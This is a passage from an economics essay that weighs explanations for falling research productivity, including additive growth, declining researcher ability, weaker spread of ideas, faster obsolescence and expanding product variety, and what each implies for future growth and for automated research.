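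Research productivity has fallen even if technology grows by constant amounts, as Philippon finds, rather than by constant percentages. If American technology had gained exactly the same amount each year while research effort rose 23-fold, the absolute gain per unit of research would have fallen 23-fold, which is more than the 14-fold fall in the table.

The straight line also depends on how economists measure technology. If they measured it by its long-run effect on income per person, which rises with roughly the 1.5th power of TFP, the same history would curve upwards. By contrast, a series that grows at a constant percentage rate would keep a constant percentage rate after any such conversion.

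Additive growth is the most serious of the measurement arguments for anyone who wants to extrapolate the long acceleration. If technology normally improves by a constant amount each year, its percentage growth rate falls over time and can rise only when the yearly amount rises. Using British data from 1600 and American data from 1890, Philippon finds that the yearly amount rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. He interprets the modern acceleration as these three steps. If he is right, a smooth curve drawn through them would imply a continuous acceleration that never took place.

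But a line that bends upwards three times in three centuries looks much like acceleration over the whole period. The intervals between the bends were about 180 and 100 years, and two intervals are too few to tell whether another bend is due this century or whether 1930 was the last. A forecaster who accepts Philippon's account therefore needs a specific reason, other than the trend, to expect another bend.

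### Whether new researchers are less able

Research effort may have grown less than measured if the people who joined were less suited to research. Researchers rose from 0.6 per cent of the American labour force in 1960 to 1.4 per cent in 2017, and many of the most gifted people would have become researchers even when there were few places. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 per cent over those years.

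Nobody measures research ability directly, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from pay. They combined census data with a survey that asks college graduates what they mainly do at work. People who left research had earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the borderline between research and other work are weaker researchers than average. Pay also became more unequal among researchers and among other graduates, as one would expect if less able people were joining both groups.

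Ekerdt and Wu then fitted a model in which people decide whether to go to college and, if they do, whether to go into research. Almost all of the estimated fall in ability comes from the expansion of colleges. Graduates became a much less select group as their share of the labour force rose from 10 per cent in 1960 to 37 per cent in 2017. Research became slightly more selective among graduates, as the share who became researchers fell from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent.

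Dividing research spending by wages fully corrects for such differences in talent only if the wage is what a person of fixed ability earns. Suppose a country has 100 researchers who earn 100,000 dollars each, or 10 million in total. Later it has 600 researchers with half the ability on average, and the pay for a given ability has not changed. They earn 50,000 dollars on average, or 30 million in total. Dividing 30 million by the original wage gives a research effort of 300, which is right, since the 600 can do the work of 300 of the original researchers. Dividing it by the new average wage gives 600, which is just the number of researchers, with no correction for their lower ability.

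The wage that Bloom and colleagues use lies between these two cases. It is the average pay of male college graduates, most of whom are not researchers. If researchers became less able relative to other graduates, their lower relative pay would reduce measured research effort, as it should. But if all graduates became less able together, spending and the wage would both be lower, and dividing one by the other would cancel out the change. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that almost all of the decline in ability is of this shared kind. Dividing spending by output per person instead is only a partial check, because pay for a given level of skill may have risen faster than output per person.

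Other evidence also suggests that ability fell. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002. In a July 2026 appendix, they report that young American scientists and engineers in a survey begun in 1997 had lower and more varied test scores than those in a similar survey from 1979. Other workers showed no such change. Inventors who started in the 2010s also received fewer citations for their early patents than those who started in the 1980s, but Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the burden of knowledge could explain this instead.

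The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Ekerdt and Wu put it at about 60 per cent in a draft from May 2024, at 49 per cent that November, and at 52.6 per cent for 1960 to 2021 in the 2026 appendix. All these figures assume that changes in who went to college and into research caused the whole increase in pay inequality among graduates. Pay may have become more unequal for other reasons, such as technology that rewards the best-paid workers. Their sensitivity analysis shows that the latest estimate would drop to roughly 45 per cent if a tenth of the increase had another cause.

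### What a fall in ability would mean for growth

A halving of ability explains a factor of two in the 41-fold fall in research productivity, which leaves a fall of about 20-fold unexplained. The fall in ability has a bigger effect on β. Ekerdt and Wu assume that the number of researchers grew by 2.6 per cent a year and TFP by 1.5 per cent, so β is 2.6/1.5, or about 1.7, before correcting for ability. Their estimate implies that ability fell by about 1.2 per cent a year, so research talent grew by only 1.4 per cent a year and β drops to about 0.9.

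These values are lower than 3.1 even before the correction, because Ekerdt and Wu count people rather than spending and cover a different period. Their growth rate for researchers also looks low. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the number of researchers rose more than six-fold in 57 years, which is over 3 per cent a year. That rate would put β at about 2.1 before the correction and 1.3 after it.

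One can also apply their correction to the figures of Bloom and colleagues, which show research productivity falling by 5.1 per cent a year. Subtracting 1.2 points for declining ability leaves a fall of 3.9 per cent, which lowers β from 3.1 to about 2.4 and raises the returns to research (r) from 0.32 to about 0.42. With population and research effort both growing by 1 per cent a year, technology would eventually grow by 0.42 per cent a year instead of 0.32. Ekerdt and Wu start from a lower β and find that this growth rate rises from 0.58 to 1.08 per cent.

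The decline in ability should stop once the share of people who go to college and into research levels off. If that decline were the only cause of falling research productivity, productivity would then stop falling too. On these estimates, research productivity would keep falling, but more slowly, because β is still well above zero. Growth could slow at the same time, since a rising research share has supplied much of the increase in research effort.

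The duplicated work that λ measures depends on the total number of researchers, but the effect of selection on their average ability depends on the share of people who do research. If a population doubles and the share stays the same, there are twice as many people at every level of talent, and the average ability of researchers does not change. Population growth used to supply most additional researchers, but in the twentieth century many came from a rise in the share. Data from that century therefore understate how useful extra researchers would be if more output again led to more people, and the feedback from output to research could be somewhat stronger than an r of 0.32 implies.

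### All the corrections together

The corrections are separate, so combining them shows how much of the fall in research productivity they could explain at most. Adding half a point of missing growth to the 2000s, and nothing to the 1930s, reduces the fall for the American economy from 41-fold to 29-fold. If researchers also became half as able, the fall shrinks to about 14-fold. Technology roughly tripled over the period, so counting absolute gains instead of percentages reduces the fall further, to about five-fold.

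That decline is much smaller than the published one, and reaching it requires a generous choice at every step. Even so, the same amount of research talent would add only about a fifth as much to technology each year as it did in the 1930s.

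## The view that ideas come as easily as before but add less to growth

Even after every correction for mismeasurement, each researcher adds far less to growth than in the 1930s. But Bloom and colleagues did not count ideas when they studied the whole economy. They measured growth and inferred the ideas from it, so their result combines two steps:

growth per researcher = ideas per researcher × growth per idea

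Depletion reduces the number of ideas each researcher produces, but growth per idea can fall for other reasons. In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Karthik Tadepalli imagines that researchers keep breeding better seeds but farmers don't buy them. Crop yields would stagnate, and anyone who looked only at yields would conclude that plant breeders had run out of ideas.

### Four tests of whether ideas are harder to find

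Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measured the two steps separately. They linked American patents to confidential census records of almost all private employers from 1977 to 2021. Inflation-adjusted research spending in these records rose 2.9-fold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, which is the same puzzle Bloom and colleagues described. They used patents to count ideas and tested four possible meanings of "harder to find".

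The simplest measure of research productivity is the number of patents produced per dollar of research. Over four decades, this rose by about half among firms in the government's research surveys, but ended slightly below its starting level among listed companies. Earlier studies that found a decline concentrated on listed companies or manufacturers, so they may have missed a growing share of invention. Manufacturers' share of American patents fell from over 70 per cent in the 1970s to 30 per cent in the 2010s.

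Ideas could also be harder to find in the sense that extra research achieves less. Fort and colleagues tested this by tracking how each firm's patents changed as its research spending changed. In the late 1970s, 1 per cent more spending went with 0.26 per cent more patents. By 2012–16 the figure was 0.48 per cent. At these rates, a firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 40 per cent more in 2012–16. Many patenting firms never appear in the research surveys, so Fort and colleagues repeated the test with three measures based on payrolls, such as pay in research laboratories. The response was flat or rising in nearly every case.

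If a common pool of ideas were being used up, all firms would produce fewer patents than expected from their research spending. Fort and colleagues tested for this by estimating an effect shared by all firms in each five-year period. They did so for 18 combinations of firms, patent measures and research measures, and found a clear long-run decline in only two. However, one of these is the most direct combination, which relates the number of patents to research spending, and they accept that it gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain. The decline is also partly a result of the stronger response to research, since a steeper line through the same points has to start lower.

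Finally, the link between firms' patents and their sales has not weakened, as it might have if ideas now did less for the firms that have them. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's tended to have sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. When Fort and colleagues looked at total sales instead, and included firms that opened or closed, the link was weaker but did not fade over time. They used this second version to break down the sales growth of patenting firms, with figures in percentage points over five years.

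| Period | Total growth | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict some growth in every period and about a quarter of the total over forty years. "Everything else", which includes recessions, regulation and the effect of other firms' ideas, reduced growth after 2007. Its decline depends on the starting point, because it was also very negative in the recession years around 1980. The peak in 1987–92 is partly artificial, since census data on finance begin in 1992.

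### Whether patents are a good count of ideas

A patent can protect anything from a new medicine to a slightly better bottle cap, so Fort and colleagues used two measures of patent quality. The first was how often other firms' patents cited a patent in the five years after it was granted. They excluded a firm's citations of its own patents because firms sometimes file clusters of related patents to block competitors.

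For the other measure, a computer compares a patent's text with the text of patents from the years before and after it. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that it introduced something others then took up. Fort and colleagues call the top 5 per cent of patents since 1836 "breakthroughs", including those for the telephone, the typewriter and frozen food.

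Citations per research dollar rose and then levelled off in the last decade of the data. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, fell sharply, and ended above where they started. These results make it less likely that firms just filed more trivial patents. But as patents multiply, each one has more later patents that might cite it, a weakness of citation counts that also arises in the dispute over disruptive science.

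In some industries, patents have clearly grown faster than useful inventions. Schweizer Monat's *There's more innovation than ever* reports that American drug patents have quadrupled since 1985, while the number of new medicines has risen by only 60 per cent, so there are 2.5 times as many patents per new medicine as there were then. If the same had happened across the economy, a 50 per cent rise in patents per research dollar would conceal a 40 per cent fall in ideas per dollar.

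Fort and colleagues reply that weaker patents should add less to a firm's growth, but the link between patents and growth has not weakened. This reply works if some firms lowered their standards more than others. But if all firms gradually filed more patents for each idea, the firms with the most new ideas would still have the fastest-growing patent stocks, and the link would remain. The change would appear as slower growth from sources other than patents, which is what Fort and colleagues found.

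Patents also leave out inventions that firms keep secret. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that these might matter more for growth and might have become harder to find. Their estimates also aren't causal, because a promising technology may lead a firm both to do more research and to patent more. They answer that such opportunities would have had to grow over the decades to produce a rising trend, which hardly suggests that ideas are running out. This seems right, at least for the kinds of invention that firms patent.

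A bigger difficulty is that the patent data count new patents, whereas research productivity is percentage growth per researcher. If each patent adds equally to the stock of ideas, patents per researcher measure absolute gains, which rise whenever β is below one, even while percentage gains fall. Suppose the stock tripled while patents per researcher rose by half. Each researcher's percentage contribution would then have halved, and β would be about 0.6. If β were 3.1, the economy-wide estimate, patents per researcher would have fallen by about 90%. Taken at face value, the patent data therefore contradict that estimate, but they do not show that β is zero.

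The table raises the same doubt. Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points of growth in each period, with no upward trend, while research spending nearly tripled. Growth from patents per research dollar therefore fell by roughly two-thirds. Fort and colleagues explain that their method could not have shown a steady rise, because a firm's patent stock grows fastest when it files its first patents. They find that the nation's total stock of patents did grow at a rising rate. But that rate would have needed to nearly triple to keep up with research spending.

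Their data also begin too late to cover most of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured, which took place before the 1980s. No one has run these tests on those earlier decades.

### Ideas that spread less

Growth from everything else includes whatever a firm gains from other firms' ideas. Fort and colleagues suggest that these spillovers may have declined, perhaps because firms have become better at keeping rivals away from their inventions. They did not measure spillovers but consider doing so the natural next step for research.

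If spillovers declined, so that fewer firms could use each new idea, a researcher would add less to national growth even when her employer gained as much as before. Bloom and colleagues would then be right that growth per researcher has fallen, but wrong that it fell because ideas became harder to find.

Depletion of widely useful ideas could also cause such a decline. Almost every factory could use the electric motor. If recent inventions are useful in fewer places, spillovers would shrink even if markets worked as before, and it would be fair to say that widely useful ideas had become harder to find. The data do not separate these possibilities. Some of the missing growth may also be abroad, since the census records only sales from American sites, and many firms now design products in the United States and manufacture them elsewhere.

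### Research that makes rivals' products obsolete

Research may also have become more valuable to each firm without becoming more valuable to the economy. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, using about 670,000 yearly records of individual plants. Between 1977 and 1991, a firm that doubled its research could expect the TFP of its plants to be about 0.7 per cent higher the next year. Between 2008 and 2018, the gain was about 1.3 per cent. The result was similar when they used only the differences in research spending that tax credits could explain, which reduces the risk that it reflects successful firms spending more on research.

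They then calculated the yearly return on research. If research loses 15 per cent of its value each year, a common assumption, an extra dollar of accumulated research brought a firm about 9 cents of revenue a year in the earliest period and about 24 cents in the latest. Such a large rise needs explaining, because firms should keep adding research until the return only just covers its cost. For each dollar invested, that means:

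yearly return = interest rate + obsolescence rate

The obsolescence rate is the share of its value that research loses each year as better products arrive. Ando and colleagues ruled out interest rates, which had fallen, and tax treatment, which had become more generous. They also ruled out higher pay for scientists and several other causes, which left faster obsolescence. As a check, they estimated the obsolescence rate from how much firms cut their research when rivals in the same industry spent more. The estimate rose from about 12 per cent a year in the earliest period to about 32 per cent in the latest. At the lower rate, research loses half its commercial value in a little over five years, and at the higher rate in under two.

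The spreadsheet market of the early 1980s is an example. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. In 1983 Lotus released a better design, which quickly took over the market. VisiCalc's owners lost the value of their research, but spreadsheet users gained.

Private returns to research can rise while total growth does not. Suppose two firms, North and South, each sell pumps worth 100 million dollars a year, and North spends 10 million on research to develop a pump for which its customers will pay 5 million more a year. If customers rarely change supplier, North's sales rise by 5 million and South's stay the same. If customers switch easily, North also takes 10 million of sales from South and gains 15 million in total, so its research looks three times as productive. In both cases the two firms' combined sales grow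 by 2.5 per cent, from 200 to 205 million.

South then has to develop a better pump to win back its customers. If both firms double their research to protect their sales and the total still grows by 2.5 per cent, growth per researcher has halved, even though a successful project pays each firm more than before.

This could also explain the pattern that Fort and colleagues found. Firms with many new patents would grow faster than their rivals, so the link between a firm's patents and its growth would stay strong. The sales they took from other firms would lower average growth, and that decline would appear in the part of growth not attributed to patents.

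When research becomes obsolete faster, firms also need more of it just to maintain what they have. A firm that spends 100 million dollars a year eventually builds up research worth about 830 million if 12 per cent becomes obsolete each year, but only about 310 million if 32 per cent does. At the higher rate, it would have to spend more than two and a half times as much to maintain the larger amount. In a July 2025 revision, Ando and colleagues conclude that faster obsolescence has reduced the contribution of research to productivity growth. This effect should fade once the obsolescence rate stops rising, because accumulated research then grows as fast as spending again.

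The evidence for this account is partly indirect. The obsolescence rates have wide margins of error, and the estimate for the 1990s is lower than the one for the 1980s. Returns rose by 10 to 32 percentage points, depending on the assumed rate, while obsolescence rose by 19, so the return after obsolescence may have risen or fallen. The study also covers only manufacturing, which now produces less than a third of American patents.

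### Productive firms and slow followers

National productivity also rises when workers move to more productive firms. Suppose one firm produces $200,000 per worker and another produces $100,000, and each employs 50 people. Average output per worker is $150,000. If ten people move from the second firm to the first, the average rises to $160,000, although nobody has invented anything.

*Declining Dynamism, Allocative Efficiency, and the Productivity Slowdown* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2017) divides American productivity growth into improvement inside the average firm and gains from workers moving to more productive firms. Improvement inside the average firm hardly changed between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s. Most of the slowdown came from a fall in the gains from movement. Workers were still moving to more productive firms, but more slowly, so Tadepalli overstates the result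 when he writes that less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

The average used by Decker and colleagues counts every firm equally, and about 90 per cent of firms have fewer than 20 workers. Among the largest firms, productivity growth did slow, and the fastest-improving firms improved less than before. The authors therefore find it hard to separate worse allocation from slower technical progress as the cause.

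In a later study, *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2018), Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues found that firms that become more productive no longer hire as many extra workers as they once did. Among young high-tech firms, this response fell after 2000 to between half and two-thirds of its peak in the 1990s. They calculated that by 2010 the weaker response was lowering TFP growth in high-tech manufacturing by as much as two percentage points a year. In the version published in 2020, they describe the evidence for a drag on national productivity as only "suggestive".

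Ando, Bessen and Wang link this slowdown to obsolescence. A firm with a better product has less reason to build a factory if a rival may soon replace that product. In *Is R&D rivalry slowing the growth of productive firms?* (2025), they estimate that growing technological rivalry explains most of the decline in job movement between firms.

Other economists put more weight on weaker imitation. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, Akcigit and Ates used a model of leading and lagging firms to compare possible causes of falling business start-ups and rising market concentration. The main cause in their model is that lagging firms learn less from leaders than they used to. This also reduces innovation by leaders, who have less reason to improve when no competitor is close behind. They add that patenting has become more concentrated among firms that already own the most patents, which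 suggests that leaders use patents to keep knowledge to themselves.

Tadepalli points out that the model includes only the chance that a laggard catches up, not the reason. Laggards may know what the leader does but lack the money or customers to copy it. Weaker imitation is also hard to reconcile with faster obsolescence, since leaders whose rivals cannot catch up should keep their advantage longer. Both could be true if leaders are mostly making other firms' products obsolete. Ando and colleagues did find that research raises productivity about twice as much at an industry's largest firm as at other firms.

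The technology policy think tank ITIF argues in *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) that the gap between leading firms and laggards can widen because the leaders have improved, and that laggards are still innovating. That may be true in some industries. But if leaders had pulled ahead while other firms improved at the old rate, national productivity growth should have risen, and it has not.

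Research may also take place in the wrong firms. Lehr (2026), in *Did R&D Misallocation Contribute to Slower Growth?*, found large and lasting differences in the return on research among listed American companies. Moving research from low-return to high-return firms would raise growth without adding researchers. He estimates that this misallocation reduced the rate of productivity growth by 11 per cent between 1975 and 2014, and that the increase in misallocation explains about a third of the slowdown.

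### More researchers or better markets

Tadepalli concludes that people who want faster growth should pay less attention to how science works and more to the markets that turn inventions into output. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, applies this argument to AI in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It warns that millions of AI researchers might not bring a boom if a shortage of ideas was never the main problem. It suggests slower spread of ideas, slower workforce growth, and regulation as possible obstacles. It favours policies that help people start companies and help workers, capital and ideas move between firms.

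Markets cannot explain every case of falling research productivity. The unsold seeds Tadepalli describes could account for slow growth in crop yields. But Bloom and colleagues counted new drugs when regulators approved them, before they went on sale, and research per drug still rose five-fold. Transistor density is also a technical measure, and each doubling took more research than the last. Weaker competition since 1980 cannot explain the decline between the 1930s and the 1960s either.

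The effect of adding researchers depends on how the obstacles work. Suppose growth is 2 per cent a year and a quarter of it comes from firms' own new ideas, the share that Fort and colleagues found among patenting firms. If doubling the number of researchers doubled only that quarter, growth would rise to 2.5 per cent. Under the depletion view, doubling the number of researchers would have a larger effect at first, but the effect would fade after raising technology by about 25 per cent in total.

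If ideas still came as easily as before, the smaller boost to growth would not fade. Half a percentage point of extra annual growth adds up to a 25 per cent gain after about 45 years, and the gain keeps growing after that. The Economic Innovation Group's warning is therefore strongest for the next few decades. Over a longer period, adding researchers would achieve more under this view than if ideas were getting harder to find.

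Better markets could raise growth sooner, because they would put existing inventions to use. But if TFP grows by 1.5 per cent a year, removing all the misallocation that Lehr estimates would add less than 0.2 percentage points to that rate. Helping laggards catch up could add more, but only until they reached the leaders. For growth to keep accelerating, researchers would still have to produce new ideas at a rising rate.

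## The view that research is spread over ever more products

Growth per researcher can fall even if ideas come easily and markets put them to good use, because a larger economy spreads its researchers over more kinds of product. Several economists built growth models on this idea in the late 1990s, after Jones objected that Romer's model predicts far too much growth. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998) gives a simple version. Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos with Peter Thompson published others in 1998 and 1999. Economists call these second-wave endogenous growth models. As in Romer's model, a constant number of researchers can sustain growth forever, but a larger number does not make growth faster.

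Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of merchant ships in the 1930s. Gilfillan noticed that inventors often solve one problem in many ways at about the same time. James Watt devised a linkage to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, and a 1901 book showed 20 ways to do the same job. Another book described 18 radically different methods of contraception. People benefit from having the choice, but each method needs its own researchers to improve it.

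### How more people lead to more products

In these models, a firm has to pay to develop a product before it can sell it, so it needs a market of its own to earn the money back. If the population doubles, sales of every existing product rise at first, and the higher profits attract new firms. These firms introduce new products, because sharing a market with a rival would earn them less. Firms keep entering until profits only just cover development costs again, which happens when the number of products has doubled. Each firm then has twice as many customers, who each buy half as much from it, so its sales and its incentive to do research are the same as before.

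Suppose an economy has 1,000 researchers and 100 products, and ten researchers can improve a product by 2 per cent a year.

| | Before | After researchers and products double |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Products | 100 | 200 |
| Researchers per product | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly improvement in each product | 2% | 2% |
| Growth per 1,000 researchers in the economy | 2 points | 1 point |
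| Growth per 10 researchers on one product | 2 points | 2 points |

An economist with figures only for the whole economy would conclude that research productivity had halved. On every single product, it has not changed.

The wider choice does make people better off once. In Young's model:

income per person ∝ quality × (number of products)^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between products. If σ is 4, a common assumption, doubling the number of products raises income per person by 2^(1/3), or about 26 per cent. Through this effect, population growth of 1 per cent a year adds about a third of a percentage point to annual growth in income per person. Howitt's version also includes land. As population grows, the loss from having less land per person cancels out the gain from more variety.

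The result depends on a precise combination of assumptions. A constant number of researchers must be able to improve a product by the same percentage forever, so β must be zero within each product. Creating new products must also not get easier as their number grows. Young shows that if it does get easier, a larger population leads to faster growth again, as in Romer's model. He also shows that a larger economy could grow more slowly if greater variety weakened firms' incentive to improve quality.

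The models also have to account for research growing much faster than population. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If the number of products had grown in line with population, at 1 per cent a year, it would only have doubled, and researchers per product would have risen about 11-fold. In Young's model, a rising share of people in research creates extra products too, so researchers per product could have stayed constant, but only if the number of products rose 23-fold as well. With σ at 4, that much new variety would by itself add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth, which is nearly all the growth in TFP. Young accepts that growth from a rising research share is temporary, and that such economies may only be able to sustain much slower growth than they have achieved.

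These models also remove the usual explanation for the long acceleration. If more people lead only to more products, population growth before 1900 cannot have steadily raised the growth rate of technology. Young notes that Kremer's main finding, that larger populations grew faster, would also appear if higher incomes made populations grow faster. But this alternative does not explain why, after thousands of years of isolation, the regions with the most people also had the most advanced technology.

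### Falling research productivity within single products

If these models are right, research productivity should not fall within a single product. Bloom and colleagues chose their case studies to test this. Research productivity fell for chips and most crops, so β was above zero within these products too.

A defender of the models could reply that chips are not one product. If the number of chip makers had grown as fast as chip research, each firm might have had a constant number of researchers. Partly for this reason, Bloom and colleagues also studied listed companies. Research effort within these firms grew by between 2.4 and 8.8 per cent a year, depending on the sample, while growth per unit of effort fell. But they could follow only firms that survived for at least two decades, and such firms probably expanded their research more than most.

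They also considered the opposite extreme, in which no product improves and all growth comes from new ones. In that case, the 41-fold fall in the figures for the whole economy is a fall in the productivity of research on new products.

Bloom and colleagues admit in their conclusion that there is a gap between the two tests. Suppose 100 researchers create new products and another 100 improve existing ones. Decades later, 100 still create new products, but 4,500 improve existing ones. Total research has risen 23-fold, so if growth has stayed the same, research productivity has fallen both within products and in the economy as a whole. But the 100 researchers creating new products may still be as productive as ever.

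Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely, because they know of no growth model in which it happens while population grows. If research on new products had stayed so productive, one would expect more people to have moved into it. They leave this "loophole" for others to explore.

### New products that restart progress

*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which improving any one product gets harder but long-run growth stays constant. Established firms improve their products until they run out of ideas. New firms then introduce different products, which are easy to improve at first. For example, engineers refined film cameras from simple boxes into single-lens reflex cameras. When little was left to improve, the digital camera opened up new work on sensors, image processing and software. Southwood makes a similar argument about moving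 to new fields.

In the model, a firm can improve its product at a steady rate until a random event ends its progress for good. The product then falls behind the average and eventually leaves the market. Aghion and colleagues set the model's numbers to match American data on how often workplaces close and how large they are. With these numbers, a new product improves by about 4.4 per cent a year for a little over four years on average. At any time, about 40 per cent of products are still improving, so improvement adds 1.78 percentage points a year to growth. A growing variety of products adds 0.33 points, and the arrival of new products of below-average quality subtracts 0.11, for total growth of 2 per cent a year.

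The number of products still grows with population, so a larger population does not speed up growth in the long run. Research productivity therefore falls in the economy as a whole, as it has in the data.

In the model, if population growth drops from 1 per cent a year to zero, long-run growth in income per person falls only from 2 to 1.78 per cent, whereas in semi-endogenous models it eventually falls to zero. However, the model does not cover a shrinking population, which forecasters expect later this century.

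Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that each new product starts at a fixed fraction of the current average quality, about 87 per cent in their example. The makers of the first digital cameras would inherit most of what a century of work on other products had achieved. If every new product instead started from the same low level, average quality would stop rising, and growth would depend on population again. Aghion and colleagues support the assumption with evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did.

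The second is that the cost of introducing a new product rises only as fast as wages, so introducing one always takes the same amount of labour. If the cost rose faster, fewer firms would enter, the number of researchers on each product would rise, and growth would become explosive. Aghion and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Christopher Laincz and Peretto, who found that the number of American firms grew in line with population and that research workers per firm stayed roughly constant. That average can hold steady even though research grew quickly at the long-lived companies that Bloom and colleagues followed.

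The model shows that falling research productivity within fields is compatible with constant growth, but not that the American economy works this way. Its first assumption nearly assumes the conclusion, since Gordon's case for slower growth is that new products no longer open up as much room for progress as electricity and the combustion engine did. The four-year average is also hard to compare with real technologies, because it comes from closures of shops, offices and factories, while researchers kept raising chip density and corn yields for more than forty years.

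### The gains from making fewer products

In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of his 2025 paper, the economist Philip Trammell found a problem with almost all these models. If growth depends on the number of researchers per product, a country can speed up growth by making fewer products.

If the government in the earlier example, with 1,000 researchers and 100 products, cut the number of products to 50, each product would have 20 researchers and improve by 4 per cent a year instead of 2. With σ at 4, the loss of variety would immediately lower income by about 21 per cent. Faster growth would make up for this in about 12 years, and after 50 years people would be more than twice as rich as they would have been without the cut. Halving the number of products again would double the growth rate again and immediately lower income by another 21 per cent.

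Trammell shows that in most of these models, a country that reduced its number of products fast enough could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Davidson had already noticed that in one of Peretto's later models, just holding the number of products fixed would usually make growth accelerate without limit.

The models give infinite output only if the range of products can shrink towards zero and researchers can switch between products instantly. With more realistic limits, reducing variety would still bring enormous gains. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a working paper, calculates that permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a 100-fold rise in income. No government seems to have noticed that such large gains are available, which is a good reason to doubt the models.

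Trammell sees two ways to keep the theory. The first is to assume that adding researchers to a product soon stops helping. Young's original model makes this assumption, and it is the only one he found that avoids the problem. In Young's formula, the number of researchers a product needs rises exponentially with the improvement a firm wants in one period. If it takes ten people to keep a product at its present quality, for example, it might take 100 to double the quality, 1,000 to triple it and 10,000 to quadruple it. Crowding researchers onto fewer products then achieves little, so spreading them out wastes less. Aghion and colleagues capped the speed of improvement in their own model after Trammell and Charles Jones pointed out the problem.

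The other way is to accept the conclusion. Each entrepreneur needs a patent or trade secret to make money, so the economy keeps paying people to reinvent what already exists, and consumers get only a slightly better choice of similar products. If so, growth could have been far faster all along.

Trammell thinks that most of the long fall in research productivity comes from ideas getting harder to find. He still gives the second-wave models some weight, partly because many growth theorists believe them, and he agrees with Aghion and colleagues that the data on single products have not settled the question. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* is more critical of these models. It calls the assumption of severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable" and concludes that the growing number of products is probably not the main reason growth has failed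 to accelerate.

### What the two answers imply if machines do the research

If each product has a maximum speed of improvement, machines that do research cannot push growth up all at once. Trammell gives the example of an assembly line, whose efficiency no team could double in five minutes, however large or brilliant. But if machines also do all other work, output can grow quickly without any new ideas, because robots can build more robots. Better methods then let them do so faster and faster. If efficiency improves by at most g a year, output grows at best like:

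output ∝ e^(e^(gt))

The growth rate then rises exponentially without limit, but perhaps slowly. If robots at first allow output to grow by 10 per cent a year, and efficiency improves by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate doubles every 35 years and reaches 30 per cent, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 55 years. If efficiency could improve by 10 per cent a year, growth would reach that threshold in 11 years. Nobody has measured the maximum rate of improvement, but it may be high for some products, since chip makers raised transistor density by 35 per cent a year for decades.

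If the economy has instead been wasting most of its research, automated researchers could bring very fast growth just by agreeing to work on a narrow range of products. This would not require robots that build robots, and the automated researchers would not have to be smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of a few generations ago.

Trammell finds this much less plausible, because a single country, company or charity could have concentrated its research on a few products at any time and gained immense wealth. He accepts that markets may well produce too many trivially different goods, such as brands of pencil, but he doubts that there is waste on this scale. The chip industry is also evidence against this view, since an 18-fold rise in research did not make chip density grow any faster.

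## Whether falling research productivity rules out another acceleration

If accelerating growth is over for good, research productivity should have fallen. But it should also have fallen if growth could speed up again, because all five explanations predict a decline in the measured figures. Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely under the first than under the second. In odds, the rule is:

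new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the acceleration is over ÷ chance of the evidence if it could return)

Suppose someone starts with even odds that the acceleration is over. She thinks a large fall in research productivity was 95 per cent likely if it is over and 80 per cent likely if it could return. Seeing the fall multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises her probability from 50 to 54 per cent.

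The 80 per cent is debatable, because somebody in 1930 who believed that growth could speed up again might have expected a 23-fold rise in research to make it do so. If the fall in research productivity had only a 40 per cent chance under that view, the probability that acceleration is over would rise to 70 per cent, which is a substantial change but far from proof. The same fall is much stronger evidence against Romer's assumption of constant research productivity. If it had a 1 per cent chance under that assumption and an 80 per cent chance under a rival, even odds between the two would become 80 to 1 in favour of the rival.

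To choose between the remaining explanations, economists need observations for which the explanations predict different results. A long period of much faster growth in research would provide them. The table shows what each explanation predicts if research effort, which has grown by about 4 per cent a year in America, were to grow by 10 per cent a year for two decades.

| Explanation | Prediction after 20 years |
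|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find at the measured rate (β = 3.1) | TFP growth rises from 1.4 to about 2.7 per cent a year |
| Ideas are close to running out | TFP growth rises little or falls, and β increases |
| Part of the fall reflects less able researchers (β = 2.4) | TFP growth rises to about 3.3 per cent, if new researchers are as able as existing ones |
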